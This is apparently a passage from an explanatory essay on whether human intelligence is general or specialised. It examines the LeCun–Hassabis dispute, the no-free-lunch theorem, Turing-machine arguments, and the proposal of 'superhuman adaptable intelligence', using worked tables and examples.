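How broad a person's intelligence seems also depends on what help she has. She may be unable to fix her boiler today but manage it tomorrow with a manual, some spanners and her neighbour's advice. If we tested her without any of these, we would underestimate what she can do, but if we allowed them all, we would credit her with some of her neighbour's skill.

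## Is human intelligence itself specialised?

Human intelligence is specialised compared with an ideal system that could solve every problem, but it isn't narrow in the way a dancing robot is. Two prominent AI researchers argued publicly about this in December 2025, and much of their disagreement was over the word "general".

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Paris in February 2025 that the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a misnomer because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized", according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* He put it more strongly that December in a podcast interview, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025). The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion."

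Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Universal intelligence means doing well in every computable environment, and Hassabis didn't claim that people have it. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns about. But he called brains "extremely general" and marvelled that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

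### The argument in steps

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, give a fuller version of LeCun's case. LeCun is one of the paper's four authors. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution shaped people for tasks that mattered to their survival, such as moving around and making sense of what they see.
2. People are bad at many other tasks. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is weak by the standards of chess programs.
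3. People don't notice how limited they are, because they can't perceive their own blind spots.
4. Human intelligence is therefore a set of specialised abilities, together with a remarkable talent for adapting within the range that evolution prepared.
5. AI researchers should aim for fast adaptation to useful tasks instead of generality.

Goldfeder and colleagues use evolution to explain Moravec's paradox. Walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard because our ancestors depended on walking but not on chess.

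### A scrambled eye

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, an older interview, LeCun uses a thought experiment to illustrate how specialised the brain is. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose somebody cut a baby's optic nerve and inserted a device that reconnected the fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene would reach distant parts of the visual cortex, the area of the brain that processes sight. Neurons there connect mainly to their neighbours. LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other children.

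Nobody has done this experiment, but the prediction is plausible. It suggests that the visual cortex depends on nearby points in the world being related. It is weaker evidence about people as a whole, because other people might solve the problem that the child's visual cortex couldn't. A scientist could record which fibres tend to be active together, work out which ones came from neighbouring points, and build a second device that restored the order for her.

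LeCun then counts the things a visual system might have to recognise. He treats each fibre as a signal that is either on or off, and asks how many ways, or functions, there are to sort the possible patterns of signals into "yes" and "no".

| Signals | Possible patterns | Possible yes-or-no functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | About 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 1.8 × 10^308 |
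| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

The visual cortex can compute only a minute share of the functions in the last row, so LeCun calls people "ridiculously specialized".

The count is correct, but it would lead to the same conclusion about every physical machine. Suppose it took a million billion bits to describe a brain's wiring. All the brains that could be described with that many bits would together compute at most 2^(10^15) functions. That exponent has 16 digits, while the exponent in the last row of the table has more than 300,000. A person, a chess program and a thermostat all cover practically none of the possible functions, so we can't use this count to determine which is broadest.

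Nearly all of these functions also have no structure for a learner to discover, so the only way to specify one is to list its answer for every input separately.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun and his co-authors also appeal to the *no-free-lunch theorem*. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997, which applies to programs that search for the best of many options. A similar result holds for learning. If we average over all possible yes-or-no functions and count each one equally, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen answers right.

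The smallest case has two yes-or-no questions, A and B, so there are four possible functions. The learner sees the answer to A and has to predict the answer to B. The table compares a learner that predicts the two answers will match, one that predicts they will differ, and one that always predicts yes.

| Answer to A | Answer to B | Expects a match | Expects a difference | Always predicts yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
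| Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Wrong | Right | Right |
| No | No | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Average** | | **½** | **½** | **½** |

No other learner can do better. If the answer to A is yes, only the first two functions are still possible, and B is yes in one and no in the other. If the answer to A is no, the same is true of the last two.

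More data doesn't help either. Suppose there are 10 questions and the learner has seen the answers to 7. Eight functions fit what it has seen, and for each unseen question, four of them have the answer yes and four have the answer no. In general, for n questions and any learner L:

(1 / 2ⁿ) × Σ score(L, f) = ½

The sum runs over all 2ⁿ functions f, and the score is the share of unseen questions that L gets right.

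In *Learning Abstractions*, an interview with James Manyika of Google, LeCun takes such theorems to mean that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). This is right if "small" means a small share of all possible tasks. For example, any learner tested on 100 unseen questions gets at least 75 right on only about one in 3.5 million possible functions.

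However, the theorem depends on counting all functions equally (or on some other weighting that balances out in the same way). Suppose A is whether a kettle that has just boiled will burn your hand today, and B is whether it will do so tomorrow. The answers to questions like these usually match. If we give each of the two matching functions a weight of 0.4 and each of the others 0.1, the averages change:

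| Learner | Average with equal weights | Average when answers usually match |
|---|---|---|
| Expects a match | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Expects a difference | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Always predicts yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The world has many regularities of this kind, such as that unsupported objects fall and that things that look alike often behave alike. A learner that uses them can do better than others on a huge variety of real tasks, even though it has no advantage on average across all possible functions. The theorem therefore rules out a learner that is best at everything, but it doesn't show that people are narrow, because if all possible functions were weighted equally, a person would have the same average score as a learner that always predicts yes.

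Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero. This is a good objection to building a machine that has already mastered everything. It is weaker against a machine that learns what it needs when it needs it, just as a person who could learn any of 500 trades spends time only on the few they take up. The argument also assumes that each task needs its own share of the energy, but one skill can serve many tasks.

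### Is Magnus Carlsen bad at chess?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun points out that a $30 gadget can beat you at the game. He thinks people are bad at it because they don't have enough memory to explore many continuations. If each position has about 30 legal moves, looking four moves ahead means considering 810,000 sequences and looking six ahead means considering 729 million, which a computer can do easily but a person can't.

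A chess machine's wins over people are evidence about how well people play chess, not about how broad their intelligence is. If a task counted towards breadth only when done as well as the best machine does it, chess, mental arithmetic and many other tasks would no longer count for people, but the chess machine would still have only chess.

The example also partly supports Hassabis. Goldfeder and colleagues say that it isn't particularly difficult now to create a program that plays chess much better than Carlsen, but people create these programs. Human memory is too small for the calculation, so people found a way to get a machine to do it.

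### Blind spots

People do know about some of their limitations. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list several, including a very small working memory, slow reading and arithmetic, and a tendency to lose skills and forget facts quickly. Nobody can calculate a hundred digits of pi in their head. Human plans also depend on a very particular environment, and nearly all of them would fail immediately in the deep sea, inside the Earth's crust or at the centre of a star.

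LeCun is more interested in limitations that we can't notice. His example is a container of gas. We can measure its pressure and temperature, but these give us only a tiny part of the information about where every molecule is and how it is moving. We call the rest heat and treat it as random. He thinks it is quite possible that the molecules' movements have a strong structure that we aren't wired to perceive. If so, a great many problems could never occur to us because we can't see what they are about.

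This could explain why people would feel that their intelligence is general even if it weren't. But they would feel the same if they had few blind spots, so the feeling isn't evidence either way. We also can't count these blind spots, because anyone who could describe one clearly would already have begun to notice it.

People can't hear a bat's sonar calls or see radio waves, but they discovered both with instruments and now use sonar and radio themselves. These discoveries show that our senses don't set the limits of what we can study, though not how much we are still missing.

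### What a Turing machine can do

Hassabis's other argument comes from the theory of computation. A *Turing machine* is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules, and it can run any program if it has enough time. Hassabis wrote that brains and today's large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines", and that such a general system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

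A person could run any program by following its instructions with a pencil and unlimited paper. If a chess program takes a billion steps to choose a move, a person doing one step a second would need about 32 years to work out the same move. With unlimited time and paper, anyone could play as well as the program, and Carlsen would no longer be weaker than it.

But being able to follow any set of instructions doesn't mean being able to discover the right ones. With unlimited time and memory, even the cheapest laptop could run any program, yet nobody would call it broadly intelligent before someone had installed the right software.

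No computer program can learn everything computable. If a program sees a series of yes-or-no answers and always makes a guess about the next one, we can write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite of each guess. The resulting series is computable, because a program produces it, but the first program gets every answer wrong, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

Hassabis may have meant the weaker claim that, for any computable task, some set of examples or instructions would enable the system to do it. That is true of the woman with the pencil, but also of the laptop, so it doesn't explain why people are so much more versatile than most machines.

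Goldfeder and colleagues aren't convinced that brains are even approximately as powerful as Turing machines, but they think the point is irrelevant because real people have finite memory, time and attention, and within those limits can handle only a tiny sliver of all possible problems. They are right that the limits matter. A person who needs 32 years for one chess move can't play chess in any useful sense. But the "tiny sliver" is again a share of all possible functions, and any finite system can handle only a tiny share of those.

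Hassabis's remark about what people have invented is better evidence than his appeal to Turing machines, because real people invented those things with limited time and memory.

### Adaptability as the goal

Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI). A system has SAI if it is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills rather than by a list of fixed tests, because the list would never be finished.

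Their proposal resembles Chollet's, as they acknowledge, because both are about learning new skills. But they object to calling this ability general, and they reject his view that researchers should compare machines with people. They think human performance may be a useful reference early on but is a poor guide to building machines that surpass people.

How quickly a system learns depends on what we count. AlphaZero learned chess in far fewer hours than any person, but it needed far more games. Goldfeder and colleagues mention realistic limits on resources, but they don't say how to weigh hours against examples or electricity.

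They also leave open what makes a task useful. They suggest it could be economic value or what a society agrees on, and treat the choice as a separate matter. But anyone testing for SAI would have to decide which tasks outside the human range to include, which is much the same problem as choosing weights for a measure of breadth.

A system could also learn quickly without being broad. A machine that could master any board game in a minute but couldn't learn anything else would score very well on speed alone. The definition of SAI excludes such a machine by requiring the ability to learn *every* task that people can do. So although the paper argues against generality as a goal, its own goal requires a system at least as broad as all of humanity.

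Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to do better than a single model, partly because training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at each of them, an effect they call "negative transfer". They argue that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, made dramatic progress by concentrating on that one problem.

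This may well be good engineering advice for tasks with as little in common as those two. Whether it holds for related tasks is less clear, since π0.7 folded laundry about as reliably as a specialist and could also make espresso. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that one system might match the specialists if it developed specialised parts inside. That makes their prediction hard to test, because if a single network became excellent at both kinds of folding, they could credit its specialised parts and their opponents could still call the whole network general.

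### How much of this is about words?

LeCun said in the interview with Manyika that there is "a question of vocabulary" here. He has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, but said "it's the word general that I just don't agree with".

Hassabis uses "general" differently. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he defined AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. If "general" means the full human range, then human intelligence is general by definition. LeCun objects to this usage, and Goldfeder and colleagues call it circular to define generality in human terms and then hold people up as the model of it.

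They also think Chollet contradicts himself by calling human intelligence general "in a limited sense". But people often use the word this way. A general store doesn't sell everything and a general practitioner doesn't perform heart surgery, but both cover a wider range than a shoe shop or a heart surgeon.

Once we set the word aside, the two sides agree on quite a lot:

| Claim | LeCun and his co-authors | Hassabis |
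|---|---|---|
| People could do well at every computable task in practice | No | No |
| Every finite learner is specialised to some degree | Yes | Yes |
| People can learn a wide range of tasks | Yes | Yes |
| We should call this ability "general" | No | Yes |
| Human abilities reach far beyond what evolution prepared us for | No | Yes |

Both sides could also accept that people can adapt to far more tasks than today's robots can. LeCun often says that robots still can't do what any cat can, and he told a Davos audience that we don't have domestic robots because AI has difficulty with the physical world.

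Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they define the goal of a field. If researchers believe that human intelligence is general, they may try to copy people and neglect useful things that people can't do. This is a reasonable worry about research priorities, but it isn't evidence of how broad human intelligence is.

### Beyond what evolution prepared

The last row of the table reflects a disagreement about human ability as well as about words. Goldfeder and colleagues say people adapt extremely well "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", but can't reach a high level at many tasks outside it. Hassabis thinks science and aircraft show how far beyond that range people can go.

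Whether Goldfeder and colleagues are right depends on how wide this range is. If it includes only things our ancestors actually did, such as hunting, making tools and raising children, then people have gone far beyond it. If it includes every task that uses planning, abstract thought, spatial reasoning or learning from others, it covers nearly everything people have ever done. That would make the claim hard to refute, but also compatible with human intelligence being very broad.

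Aircraft are better evidence for Hassabis's view than chess. People invented chess, and they were unlikely to invent a game they couldn't learn to play, whereas the laws of aerodynamics would be the same even if no human could understand them. Still, the gas in LeCun's container might have a structure that nobody will ever understand.

We could test a more modest version of the claim by measuring how much worse people get at learning as a task becomes less like anything in ordinary life. The experiment with disguised video games suggests that they can get much worse. But the players were adults with years of experience, so we can't tell how much of their advantage came from evolution and how much from their upbringing. It would also help to compare tasks that require about the same amount of computation, since people might otherwise do badly at an unfamiliar task simply because it is hard.
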